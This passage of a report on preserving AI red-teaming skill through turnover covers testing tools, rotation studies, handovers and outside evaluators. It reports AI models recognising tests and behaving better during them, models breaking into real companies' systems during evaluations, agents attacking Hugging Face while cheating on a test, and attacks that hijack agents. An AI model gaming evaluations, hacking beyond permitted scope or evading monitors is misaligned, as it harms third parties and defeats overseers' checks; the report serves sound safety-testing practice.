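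Seeds also need updating as models change. Many capable models can recognise a test and behave better during it, which was a problem for Petri's seeds. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic's researchers rewrote old seeds by hand to make them more realistic, added 70 new ones, and built a filter to catch implausible behaviour by the auditor. The rewritten seeds and the filter together produced a median drop of 47% in how often Claude models said they were being tested. But UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that, when asked, models could still reliably tell tests of this kind from ordinary use.

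As a side effect of the changes, several models took fewer drastic actions that nobody had asked for. To somebody who saw only the scores, this could have looked like an improvement in safety. After reading the transcripts, the researchers concluded that some models had probably missed the opportunities to misbehave because they had become too subtle.

Tools also need reviewing when companies build new kinds of product. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* checked how well PyRIT handled threats to AI agents, including attacks that corrupt an agent's memory or trick it into misusing its tools. Few of these threats mattered when most products were chatbots.

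Companies can share some of this maintenance. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, but has handed the tool's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that specialises in AI evaluation. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* now comes with more than 170 seeds and is a collaboration with UK AISI's red team. Petri should therefore survive the departure of any one of its creators, or even a loss of interest at Anthropic. But public seeds won't cover threats specific to one company's product, and developers could train models to do well on them.

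### When the reports outlast the skill

A tool can keep producing reports long after it stops finding anything new. The number of results is a poor warning sign because it depends mostly on computing power. In the first release of Petri, 111 seeds, five auditors and five judges produced 2,775 sets of scores for each model. The January 2026 tests used 181 seeds but only two auditors and three judges, so each model received 1,086 sets. The number of scores fell by more than half even though the number of human ideas, in the form of seeds, rose by 63%.

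The failure rate can mislead as well. Let f be the true share of replies that are harmful, s the share of harmful replies that the scorer catches, and e the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. Then:

reported failure rate = s × f + e × (1 − f)

Suppose 4% of the email assistant's replies are harmful at first. The scorer catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, so it reports a failure rate of about 4.6%. A year later, the assistant has new features and fails in new ways. Now 8% of its replies are harmful, but the scorer catches only 40% of them because its rules describe the old failures. The reported rate therefore falls to about 4.1% even though the true rate has doubled.

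Ana could have noticed this by reading replies that the scorer had passed. In the second year about 5% of those are harmful, so a random sample of 60 would have a 95% chance of containing at least one. But the reader would still have to recognise it as harmful. If Ana's successors have learned the job by reading only what the scorer flags, they may miss the same harmful replies that it does.

Automation can cause this loss of skill as well as hide it. A newcomer who never attacks a model by hand gets little practice at deciding what to try after a refusal. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) warns that careless automation could limit opportunities to strengthen this human work, and argues that tools should help testers develop expertise.

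A company can check for the problem by borrowing the method of *AuditBench*. A few engineers would plant several unfamiliar flaws in a private copy of the email assistant, without telling the red team what they were. The team would first run its tool as usual, then spend a few days attacking the copy by hand. If the testers found flaws that the tool had missed, they could turn those flaws into new seeds. If both the tool and the testers missed the planted flaws, the company would have good reason to distrust its recent clean reports.

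## Rotation, apprenticeship and handover

Newcomers can learn much of what playbooks and tools leave out by working with an experienced tester, but the company has to arrange this before the tester leaves.

A company can rotate engineers through the red team. An engineer who builds the email assistant might join for a year and then return to the product. The company gains engineers who know how attackers think, and the red team gains a contact who will read its next report. But rotation leaves the red team less experienced. If newcomers need four months to learn the job, a team staffed by one-year rotations spends a third of its time learning, and a team staffed by three-year rotations spends a ninth, not counting the hours that colleagues spend teaching.

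The company can also keep the same team but move testers between targets. Ana might leave the email assistant for a coding assistant while Eva takes over the email assistant. The company keeps Ana's skill, and a second person learns the product. Eva has no friends among its engineers and didn't approve last year's repairs, so she may question things that Ana had stopped noticing. A change of target can also give testers a break from distressing material. But Eva doesn't know the product's history and will spend weeks learning what Ana already knew.

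When somebody is leaving for good, the company can overlap them with a successor, though it then pays two people to do one job for a while. If Ana is leaving, her successor can ask why she chose one reply to a refusal and rejected four others, which the saved conversations don't show. Ana can also introduce the successor to the managers who trust her. Collins found this sort of personal contact behind every successful copy of the laser. However, the successor may also pick up Ana's blind spots.

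### How newcomers can improve a playbook

The organisation theorist James March (1991) showed how replacing people can improve a team's knowledge, even though newcomers usually know less than the people they replace. His paper, *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, simulated an organisation whose members learn from a shared "code" of rules and beliefs, which is also updated with what they know. In a red team, the playbook would be the code.

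Imagine 30 yes-or-no questions about a product, such as whether the email assistant obeys instructions in calendar invitations. Each has a right answer. The playbook starts blank, and each of 50 testers starts with a random mixture of right answers, wrong answers and blanks. Two things then happen in every period:

- Where a tester disagrees with the playbook, the tester adopts its answer with probability p₁. A blank in the playbook has no effect.
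- The playbook changes to match the testers who have more right answers than it does. If most of these better testers disagree with it on a question, it adopts their answer with probability 1 − (1 − p₂)ᵏ, where k is the number of them who disagree minus the number who don't.

Suppose p₂ is 0.5 and five testers are doing better than the playbook. According to the playbook, the assistant ignores calendar invitations, but four of the testers think it obeys them and one thinks it ignores them. Then k is 3, and the chance of a correction is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. If the testers had split three to two, k would be 1 and the chance would be 50%.

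Nobody in the model checks an answer against the product. The playbook improves only by incorporating answers from people who are right more often, including their mistakes. Over time the testers' answers and the playbook come to match on everything, whether or not it is true, and learning stops because no disagreement is left.

Fast training can do harm because testers who quickly adopt the playbook's answers abandon their own correct ones before those have been added to the playbook. March found that the playbook ended up most accurate when it changed quickly and the testers learned from it slowly. At the same average learning speed, a mix of fast and slow learners also did better than a group who all learned at the same rate.

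He then added turnover, giving each person a fixed chance of being replaced in each period by a newcomer with random beliefs. The average tester's knowledge fell, as expected. When people absorbed the playbook quickly, moderate turnover made it more accurate after 20 periods, because newcomers brought back some disagreement and a few of them were right. When people absorbed it slowly, turnover made the playbook worse, because there was already plenty of disagreement and people left before they had learned what they could from it.

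Turnover matters more when the right answers change. In another simulation, each answer had a 2% chance of reversing in every period, as might happen when engineers repair a weakness or add a feature. If a playbook started with every answer right and never changed, the share still right after t periods would on average be:

½ × (1 + 0.96ᵗ)

A playbook that never changed would be 72% accurate after 20 periods and 56% accurate after 50, when guessing would give 50%. March's playbook could change, but without turnover its accuracy rose at first and then also fell to the level of guesswork, because everyone had come to agree and nobody noticed that the world had changed. When about a tenth of the members left in each period, the playbook stayed moderately accurate throughout.

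### How much turnover, and of whom

In *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, Simon Rodan (2005) extended the simulation using March's original code. He found that the best turnover rate in a stable environment was only about 1% of members per period. Compared with no turnover, the best rate raised knowledge by an average of 8% in a stable environment and 42% in a changing one. These figures are presumably points on his knowledge scale rather than relative increases, since the organisation in the changing environment learned nothing without turnover.

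He also found that an organisation could withstand more turnover if its members absorbed the code quickly, with the best turnover rate roughly ten times higher than when they absorbed it slowly. So March's warning about fast training applies mainly to stable teams. A red team that loses people every few months needs to train newcomers fast, while one whose members have worked together for five years has more to gain from leaving a newcomer alone for a while. Miller and Martignoni (2016) qualify March similarly in *Organizational learning with forgetting*, finding that slower learning is not always better when the people in the model can forget.

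A team can also get new ideas without replacing anyone. In Rodan's model, members experimented by changing their beliefs at random. The organisation kept learning in a changing environment when members could experiment with anything, but it learned very little when they could experiment only on questions the code had left blank. A red-team manager who tells staff to explore only what the playbook doesn't cover would limit the team's learning in the same way.

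Who can change the playbook also matters. In Rodan's simulation, an organisation learned nothing if seniority alone decided whose beliefs shaped the code. Using seniority some of the time did little harm in a stable environment but much more in a changing one, where long service was a poorer guide to knowledge. A red team could therefore let anyone edit a playbook entry if they can reproduce the attack behind it.

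A company can't use these models to decide how often to rotate its testers. A period has no fixed length, so 1% per period can't be converted into a monthly rate. March simulated 50 people, whereas a six-person red team loses 17% of its members when one person leaves. Real testers can also find a wrong entry by trying the attack, without waiting for a newcomer to doubt it.

March's model also leaves out unwritten skill, because everything a member knows in it is an answer that the code could hold. Calantone, Zhao and Miller (2006), in *Adding interpersonal learning and tacit knowledge to March's exploration-exploitation model*, added knowledge that nobody can write down and let people learn it directly from one another. They report that these additions both extend and qualify March's conclusions. March's model therefore understates how much a red team loses when somebody like Ana leaves.

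Two of March's observations still apply well to red teams. Recruits bring less variety if the organisation picks people who already agree with its code, so a red team that hires only people who attack models the way Ana does will gain less from hiring. Each member also does best by staying while others come and go, and so has a reason to seek a permanent post while everyone else rotates. In a red team, the star tester would have the strongest case for an exemption from rotation, but that is the person whose absence the company most needs to prepare for.

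### Inspectors who return to the same plant

The clearest evidence that testers become less effective when they keep testing the same thing comes from inspections of medical device factories. Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017), in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, followed seven years of inspections by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and checked which plants later had to recall products. An investigator's verdict predicted recalls reliably at first, but became unreliable as the same investigator kept returning. Compared with an investigator's first visit to a plant, the risk of a recall was 21% higher after the second visit and 57% higher after the third, whatever the verdict.

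Ball thinks the results point to a risk of complacency, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Rotating FDA inspections at manufacturers to reduce medical device recall rate* (2017). Someone testing an email assistant for the third time could become complacent too, checking only what went wrong last time and assuming that the rest still works.

The 57% figure may be unreliable for three reasons. Of the 4,767 inspections Ball and colleagues counted, 3,197 were first visits, 1,285 were second visits and only 171 were third visits. The FDA also didn't assign investigators at random. If it tended to send the same person back to troublesome plants, recalls would rise with repeat visits even if the investigator stayed alert. Finally, the figures for individual visits come from an analysis the researchers added after their main one.

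DOTmed (2017) reported a press release's claim that rotating investigators could prevent 100 recalls a year, or 20% of the total. This is a projection, since nobody tested it by changing the investigators' schedules. A rough calculation gives a smaller reduction. If a first visit carries a recall risk of 1, a second visit 1.21, and each of the 285 later visits 1.57, the total is about 5,199, compared with 4,767 if every visit were a first visit. Rotation would then remove about 8% of the risk, even if repeat visits caused all of the increase. The researchers may have had good reasons for a higher estimate, but a manager shouldn't expect changing testers to prevent a fifth of a product's failures.

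The study judged inspectors by what happened later, not by how many faults they reported. A red team could judge its testers the same way by recording which serious flaws users or outsiders discovered after each test, and how many times the tester had already worked on that product. The comparison is weaker for discovery, because an inspector checks a plant against known requirements, which is closer to regression testing than to inventing an attack.

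### Auditors who have to leave

Auditing company accounts is a harder test of rotation, because an auditor needs both independence from the client and detailed knowledge of its business. Researchers still disagree about compulsory rotation after many empirical studies. *A structured literature review of empirical research on mandatory auditor rotation* (Florio, 2024) covers 128 of them.

Italy has required companies to change their whole audit firm since 1975. Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015), in *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?*, found that incoming firms worked 17% more hours than normal in their first year. Even so, the quality of the audited earnings was lower in the first three years after a change than in later years. They concluded that the Italian evidence doesn't support compulsory rotation.

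Another Italian study found a benefit from mandatory rotation, but it appeared before the auditor changed. Italian auditors served three-year terms and could serve at most three in a row. In the first two terms they had a reason to please the client, who could reappoint them, but the client could not reappoint them when the third ended. Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta (2016), in *Mandatory audit firm rotation and audit quality*, found that auditors became more cautious about their clients' accounts in that last term, which the researchers treat as a sign of better auditing.

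Both results fit a pattern in which Italian audits were best near the end of an auditor's term, but they suggest different causes. The auditors may have needed years to learn the client's business, or they may have become bolder once they could no longer be reappointed, or both. If the second cause matters, a red team could benefit from giving each tester a fixed end date on a product. A tester who will leave the email assistant in December, and whose next post doesn't depend on its managers, has less to lose by reporting in November that the assistant's whole design is unsafe.

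A tester who expects to spend only three months on a product probably won't spend a month building a tool for it. *Empirical evidence* (Pettinicchio, 2020) discusses a related case in auditing, where European rules require companies to change both the audit firm and the individual partner. More frequent changes bring in new perspectives more often, but they may also give auditors less reason to learn about a client.

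American rules require a smaller change. The lead partner, the accountant in charge of the audit, and the partner who reviews the work must each step aside after five years, but the firm and its other staff can stay. *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2017) used confidential records from the US audit regulator on 3,333 companies between 2008 and 2014, including 3,852 changes of partner.

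They found no general decline in quality as partners approached the five-year limit, and little sign that a new partner brought a useful fresh look. They checked a wide range of measures, including errors in the accounts and faults that inspectors found in the audits. The exception was corrections to past accounts, which companies announced more often soon after a change of partner, as one would expect if new partners noticed mistakes their predecessors had missed. The chance of an announcement averaged 6% a year and fell by about half a percentage point with each year a partner stayed. Errors in the current year's accounts didn't become more common the longer a partner stayed, so long-serving partners don't seem to have been getting worse.

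Changing the whole audit firm was more disruptive. By the study's estimates, regulators were about 14 percentage points more likely to find fault with an audit in the first year after a company switched firms. The new auditors' unfamiliarity with the client is a likely reason, although companies that switch firms may also have had unusual problems already.

Gipper and colleagues caution that they can't tell from their data whether quality would have declined in a sixth or tenth year, because nobody stayed longer than five. American auditors also work under close supervision, and the threat of lawsuits may keep them alert whether or not they rotate. Few AI red teams face comparable supervision or legal risk.

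The study also shows how a before-and-after comparison can mislead. About 38% of the partner changes happened before the five-year limit. When an early change had no obvious explanation, such as retirement or promotion, the partner's last audit was more likely to contain serious faults. Some firms were probably removing partners who had done poor work. If an AI company moves a tester after an embarrassing miss and results then improve, the improvement may only show that the tester was a bad match for the product, not that rotation helps in general.

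### Weighing independence against knowledge

Inspectors' judgements became less reliable on repeat visits, Italian audits improved with time, and American audits barely changed. The studies measured different things, but the number of people replaced probably explains part of the difference. Italian companies lost every auditor who knew their accounts, while American companies mostly lost one or two partners and kept the rest of the team. This is a reason to rotate testers one at a time, so that a colleague who knows the product remains.

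A company can also estimate how often a move is worth making. Suppose an experienced tester finds ten serious flaws a year in a product, and a newcomer finds 40% fewer for the first three months. Each move then costs:

10 × 0.25 × 0.4 = 1 flaw

Rotating testers every year is worthwhile if each newcomer finds more than one flaw that the previous tester would have kept missing. If the product is so complicated that newcomers need a year to catch up, each will miss four flaws that the previous tester would have found, and the company should rotate testers less often or have the old and new testers overlap for longer. These figures are invented, but a company could replace them with its own after two or three rotations.

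This sum treats testers as if they worked alone. Huckman, Staats and Upton (2009), in *Team Familiarity, Role Experience, and Performance*, studied project teams at an Indian software services company. Teams performed better when their members had worked together more often before and when they had more experience in their particular roles. Years at the company had no consistent effect.

Software projects are a fairly good comparison for red-teaming, since both divide technical work among people who depend on one another to finish it. But the projects had agreed goals, and a team that agrees easily may be worse at noticing what everyone has overlooked. The same concern follows from March's model. A red team can keep some of the benefit of familiarity by moving testers between products while leaving them in the same team, so they change targets more often than colleagues.

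### What an overlap can pass on

American audit firms seem to prepare well in advance for a change of partner at large clients. Gipper and colleagues found that partners' combined hours at these clients rose by about 4% in the outgoing partner's last year, and the new partner then needed no extra time in the first year. At small clients, hours did not rise before the change, and the new partner worked about 6% more hours in the first year than in a typical middle year. The researchers infer that successors at large clients were "shadowing" the outgoing partners through their final audit. The records show only hours, not whether the partners worked side by side, but the inference agrees with what people in the industry told the researchers.

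Shadowing seems to have moved the effort of learning to a time when the expert could still answer questions. For a red team, that suggests hiring the successor before the leaver's last few weeks and changing who does the work as the overlap goes on. At first Ana attacks the assistant and explains each choice aloud. Later the successor chooses the attacks and Ana asks why. By the end, the successor should be running a test without Ana in the room.

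Some of the best evidence that the form of a handover matters comes from hospitals. In *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, Starmer and colleagues (2014) tested a method called I-PASS at nine hospitals. Doctors finishing a shift told their replacements how ill each patient was, summarised the case, listed what remained to be done and explained what might go wrong. The replacements repeated the main points back. Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell by 23% and preventable harm fell by 30%.

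The hospitals also trained their staff and observed handovers, so the wording alone may not explain the improvement. The study had no separate comparison group, so other changes at the hospitals could also have contributed.

A shift handover is also far simpler than replacing an expert. It takes a few minutes per patient, both doctors already have the same training, and the outgoing doctor will usually be back the next day. Ana's successor has to learn judgement that Ana built up over years, and Ana may be about to join a competitor. I-PASS is therefore a better model for handing over unfinished work than for teaching someone to discover new attacks.

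Repeating information back is still worth borrowing. Before Ana leaves, her successor could take ten open cases, explain each weakness in their own words, and reproduce the attack from a new account. If the successor left out Ana's friendly opening messages, the attack would fail while Ana was still there to work out why.

### An illustrative year for a six-person team

None of the studies described here rotated a red team, so the following schedule is only an illustration, and its intervals are guesses. The team tests three products, with two people on each. Ana is the lead tester. Ben will leave the company at the end of December, and Gita will replace him.

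| Months | Email assistant | Coding assistant | Image generator | Other events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–May | Ana, Ben | Chloe, Dev | Eva, Farid | Paired tests in March |
| June | Ben; Ana and Eva half-time | Dev; Chloe and Ana half-time | Farid; Eva and Chloe half-time | Ana, Chloe and Eva change products |
| July–September | Ben, Eva | Dev, Ana | Farid, Chloe | Trial without Ana in September |
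| October–November | Ben, Eva, Gita | Dev, Ana | Farid, Chloe | Gita joins; paired tests in November |
| December | Ben, Eva, Gita | Ana; Dev and Farid half-time | Chloe; Farid and Dev half-time | Ben hands over and leaves |
| Next January | Eva, Gita | Ana, Farid | Chloe, Dev | |

Whenever assignments change, someone who knows the product stays on it. By the following January, at least three current team members have worked on each product, up from two at the start, even though Ben has left.

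In the paired tests, the two people on each product attack it separately for two weeks and then compare their findings. In November, Ben will have worked on the email assistant for almost a year and Eva for about five months. If Eva finds serious flaws that were already there in March, when Ana and Ben both missed them, being newer to the product probably helped her. If Ben's extra findings all depend on knowing the product's history, Eva may need longer before he goes. One pair isn't enough to tell, because Eva might simply be the better tester, so the team would have to collect several years of results across all three products.

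Gita should spend her first two weeks attacking the email assistant before she opens the playbook, because March found that a playbook gains most from people who haven't yet absorbed it. Most of her attacks will probably repeat old ones, and Ben can show her which. He should write down any he can't explain. After that, she should learn the playbook quickly, because Ben has only ten or eleven weeks left.

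The September trial tests whether Ana's handover worked. Ben and Eva test the next release of the email assistant without asking her anything. Ana attacks the same version on her own and keeps her results to herself until they have finished. If Ben and Eva find 18 flaws and Ana finds 10, including 6 of theirs, the total is 22, and 4 of those (18%) would have gone unnoticed without her. Ben should also present the findings to the product's managers himself. If they won't delay a launch until they have heard from Ana, the company depends on her reputation as well as her skill.

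The schedule takes nine and a half of the 75 months of staff time that the company pays for, or about 13%. Gita's overlap takes three months, the half-time handovers in June and December take two and a half, and Ana's separate search takes one. The other three months assume that half the effort in the paired tests merely repeats a colleague's work. A company that can't spare this much time could drop one round of paired tests. It would do better to keep the September trial, which takes little time and is the only part of the schedule that tests what would happen if Ana left.

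The company should repeat the trial each year, count the flaws that only Ana finds, and note how serious they are. If the number falls, her colleagues are learning from her. If it stays the same after they have worked beside her for two or three years, more time together probably won't help.

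## Relying on outside testers

A company that struggles to keep skilled testers can bring in outside testers, whose employers must replace anyone who leaves. OpenAI uses all five main arrangements for outside testing.

| Arrangement | Access | Continuity | Independence | Who keeps the knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert network | Selected versions of a model, often before release | Usually ends with each project | The company chooses the experts | The company keeps the results, and the experts keep their skill |
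| Bug bounty | Usually the public product | Lasts as long as the rewards, but hunters come and go | Anyone eligible can enter, but the company sets the rules | The company keeps the reports, and hunters keep their methods |
| Specialist firm | Unreleased models, often in tests the firm builds | Lasts as long as the contract | The firm needs the company's business | The firm keeps much of the test equipment and many of the records |
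| Government institute | Early access under voluntary agreements | Depends on public funding and the company's cooperation | Doesn't need the company's money, but does need its permission | The institute, with some findings shared |
| Embedded evaluator | Internal systems and some staff | From six weeks to an open-ended stay | Depends on who pays and who can block publication | The evaluator's staff, under confidentiality rules |

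### Experts hired for one model

OpenAI has used outside red-teamers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad et al., 2025). Its Red Teaming Network includes individual specialists, research institutions and civil society organisations (OpenAI, *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments*, 2025).

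Ahmad and colleagues describe a process in which OpenAI chooses outside experts based on the risks it wants to examine. It then decides which version of the model they will attack. An early version with few safeguards is best for learning what the model can do, while testing the safeguards requires a later one. The experts get instructions and a way to record what they find. Afterwards, OpenAI's staff compare the results with company policy and turn some of them into automated tests for later models.

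A fraud investigator testing the email assistant might find ten fake invoices that make it reveal bank details. Staff could turn these into 500 test messages and keep using them after she left. But she would still know more than they do about how fraudsters are likely to change their methods next year, so the company would need to hire her again or find someone like her.

A company retains less knowledge of how to run a test when outsiders bring their own methods. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes independent evaluations in which outside teams apply their own techniques to early versions of a model. The evaluations of GPT-5 covered subjects including hacking and deception. Outside methods give OpenAI a check on its own methods, but the company may not be able to repeat the tests without the people who designed them.

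Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that outside red teaming takes a lot of time and money, assesses a model at only one point in time, and can expose participants to disturbing material. They also expect testers to need more expertise as models improve, because judging a sophisticated answer requires understanding the subject. If they are right, the number of suitable experts could shrink while companies need more of them.

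### Paying for results

A company that runs a bug bounty doesn't have to choose experts in advance, because it pays whoever finds a flaw. If its most productive hunter loses interest, the reward is still open to everyone else. But some hunters find far more flaws than others, so losing a productive one could still matter.

The organiser of a bounty has to decide what counts as a flaw, how much to pay and what to do about duplicate reports. Hunters will look mainly for flaws they can be paid for, so a bounty is a poor way to find a kind of harm that nobody at the company has thought of.

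Somebody also has to check the reports. Suppose the email assistant's bounty attracts 400 reports, of which 20 describe real flaws. At half an hour each, checking all 400 takes 200 hours, or five weeks of one person's time. That person has to know the product well enough to recognise the 20 real flaws. The bounty reduces the company's dependence on people who search for flaws, but not on people who can judge them.

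### Government institutes

Government institutes can find attacks that a company's own safeguards seem to rule out. In July 2025 CAISI, the US government's testing centre, looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two new vulnerabilities but at first thought the product's other protections would stop attackers from using them. CAISI then combined the vulnerabilities with an attack that hijacks the AI agent. The combination worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

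The discovery depended on people who understood both ordinary computer security and AI agents, and early access had given them time to learn how the product was built. This is good evidence that an institute can find new flaws, although the account comes from OpenAI, which had reason to present the partnership as a success.

Institutes may also depend on suppliers. In 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, chose Scale AI to help develop and run tests. Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* argues that governments would otherwise have to build their own costly testing facilities. Scale was promoting its own services, but such facilities would indeed be expensive. A government that relies on a private firm instead also has to consider what happens if the firm loses its best testers.

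### One supplier, four laboratories

Irregular, an Israeli company founded in 2023, tests unreleased models for several leading developers. In Globes' *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm* (2026), co-founder Omer Nevo said the company had a staff of 50. In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google attacked real organisations during tests that Irregular ran.

The companies gave these accounts:

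- Anthropic was analysing test data when it began to suspect that Claude had reached the internet, and it told Irregular, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*. It made the incidents public on July 30.
- OpenAI learned from Irregular on July 29. OpenAI (2026), in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*, says that Irregular had meant to keep the test offline and had told the models they had no internet access. A configuration mistake left them connected. The fictional target had the same name as a real website, which a model then broke into.
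- Meta also blamed a mistake in Irregular's configuration. It said its model had exploited a flaw in another company's service, as CTV News' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* reports.
- Google said in September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May. It guessed a password at a company that shared the fictional target's name, and used credentials it found in public files to enter the others. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* quotes a Google executive saying that the model stopped in all three cases. Google had not thought public disclosure necessary, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026).

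Irregular accepts that it was at fault. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces all the disclosures to one test scenario, in which a model helped a dishonest employee steal data from a fictional company. Irregular's engineers had checked the company's name but missed a little-known real domain. Irregular usually had 48 to 72 hours to complete a set of evaluations, and its chief executive, Dan Lahav, later blamed human error and time pressure, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*.

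The problem was also hard to spot by reading transcripts. Irregular says incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. At that rate, someone who read 300 random transcripts would have at most a 3% chance of seeing one. Experts CNBC interviewed thought monitoring could have revealed the internet connection in time.

Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that the incidents at Irregular had more to do with how four laboratories managed a supplier than with their losing control of their models. That reading is reasonable, though the models still did harm when the barriers failed.

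Sharing a testing firm makes laboratories more likely to have problems at the same time. Suppose a firm has a 5% chance each year of making a mistake that affects all its customers. If four laboratories use four separate firms, there is a 19% chance that at least one laboratory will have a problem (1 − 0.95⁴), but almost no chance that all four will. If they share one firm, the chance of any problem falls to 5%, but it affects all four. The average number of affected laboratories is 0.2 a year in both cases. Sharing a firm therefore doesn't necessarily make each laboratory less safe, but it makes the firm's mistakes more serious for the industry as a whole.

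Likewise, if four laboratories each replaced a specialist with the same person at one supplier, her resignation would affect all of them. There is no public evidence that Irregular's testing depended on any particular employee in this way. The incidents show only that four developers were exposed to a mistake at one firm.

These incidents also don't show that companies should do all their testing themselves. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that OpenAI's internal agents attacked Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. UK AISI, a government institute, also identified 19 actions outside the permitted limits in a test it began on July 25, two of them by an OpenAI model. It had deliberately given the agents internet access but had not told them how they could use it. UK AISI noticed unusual data transfers on July 28 and contained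 the activity within about an hour. By contrast, Irregular told developers in late July about breaches that, in Google's case, dated from May.

Irregular says it will check fictional names before every run, read more transcripts and set up a team to challenge its own assumptions about security. Nevo told *Globes* that the firm had lost no clients and that its relationships with them had strengthened. Clients may have stayed because they were satisfied with the firm's response, or because few other firms could do the work.

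### Shared flaw reports

The investigation also showed that it can be awkward for a supplier to hold the evidence. A Hebrew article in *Globes* describes lawyers for all sides working out whether the laboratories could legally see the logs and transcripts of the models' behaviour. Each laboratory investigated its own part of the problem.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a shared system for reporting flaws in AI. Researchers would submit reports in a standard form and follow agreed testing rules. Developers would accept reports about a wide range of flaws and legally protect people who looked for them in good faith. A coordinating body would help pass each report to other companies whose products might have the same flaw.

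OpenAI patched the data-extraction attack before Google released models with the same vulnerability. A shared report could have put the attack on Google's list even if nobody there knew the researchers who found it. Some of the knowledge that now passes between personal contacts would then remain available when those people changed jobs.

The system would help mostly with regression testing, since somebody has to discover a flaw before anyone can report it. The coordinating body would need its own experts to decide which products were at risk, and would have to protect a collection of working attacks. Companies would also have to agree in advance on what they could share in an emergency. Irregular now recommends that kind of advance agreement for transcripts.

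### Embedded evaluators in late 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI laboratories. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to do the same with "employee-like access". By late November the two companies had announced these arrangements:

| Company | Evaluator | Work | Length | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR, six people | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No end date announced | Customer data, legal advice and model architecture are off limits |
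| Anthropic | SecureBio | Chemical and biological part of a risk report | One report at a time | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| Anthropic | Faculty, part of Accenture | Model evaluations and adversarial testing | Unclear | Access and publication rights still limited |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research, six people | Whether models secretly work against their developers | Four months | OpenAI controls which staff they can interview |
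| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Unclear | Covers one training run |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for 2027 | Can't publish results about internal models |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Problems inside models during training | Unclear | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

METR is a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Its six staff members at Anthropic have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings, and that METR can publicly dispute a redaction. Anthropic is also encouraging its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues, according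 to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

Anthropic's agreement with Accenture provides less independence, because Anthropic pays for the work directly and the two companies already run a joint business group. *Tom's Guide* mentions an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

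OpenAI's agreements offer less than Altman promised. Boise State Public Radio reports that Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list, and that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standard yet exists for such work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI can also approve the individual assessors. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the restrictions the article describes come largely from the published terms.

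The agreements leave the assessors some freedom. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms, which bar OpenAI from removing a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation to publish anything it learns only from an employee, but if OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal. Thezvi welcomes the work but points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

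Outside testers, like internal ones, need time to learn a system, and six weeks is too short to count as continuing access. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, had six days on site to investigate the Hugging Face attack. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered far less reliable than human researchers'.

### Whether outsiders solve turnover

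The best case for relying on outside testers is METR's record. METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, so it could compare each report with earlier ones even if Anthropic's staff had changed. It also stress-tested the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use internally to monitor AI agents. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks testing Anthropic's systems and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, a METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks testing OpenAI's and found several more.

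Those two exercises show that outsiders can discover things quickly, but also that the work may depend on one or two people. Their skill is no easier to replace if they work at METR instead of Anthropic, but METR then has to find the replacement. It may be better at recruiting or training people because testing is its main business.

An outside body can also have more people who know how to do a particular job. Suppose each specialist independently has a 20% chance of leaving in a given year. A laboratory with two specialists has a 4% chance of losing both that year, while an outside body with five has about a 0.03% chance of losing them all. This is probably the strongest reason to expect outsourcing to help with turnover.

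Confidentiality can remove much of that advantage. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) says that METR sorts information into six levels and limits which staff know what, partly to reduce the risk of leaks. If only two of the five specialists may know how a laboratory's system works, the chance of losing both is 4% again. The other three could still attack the system competently, but would first have to learn what those two knew.

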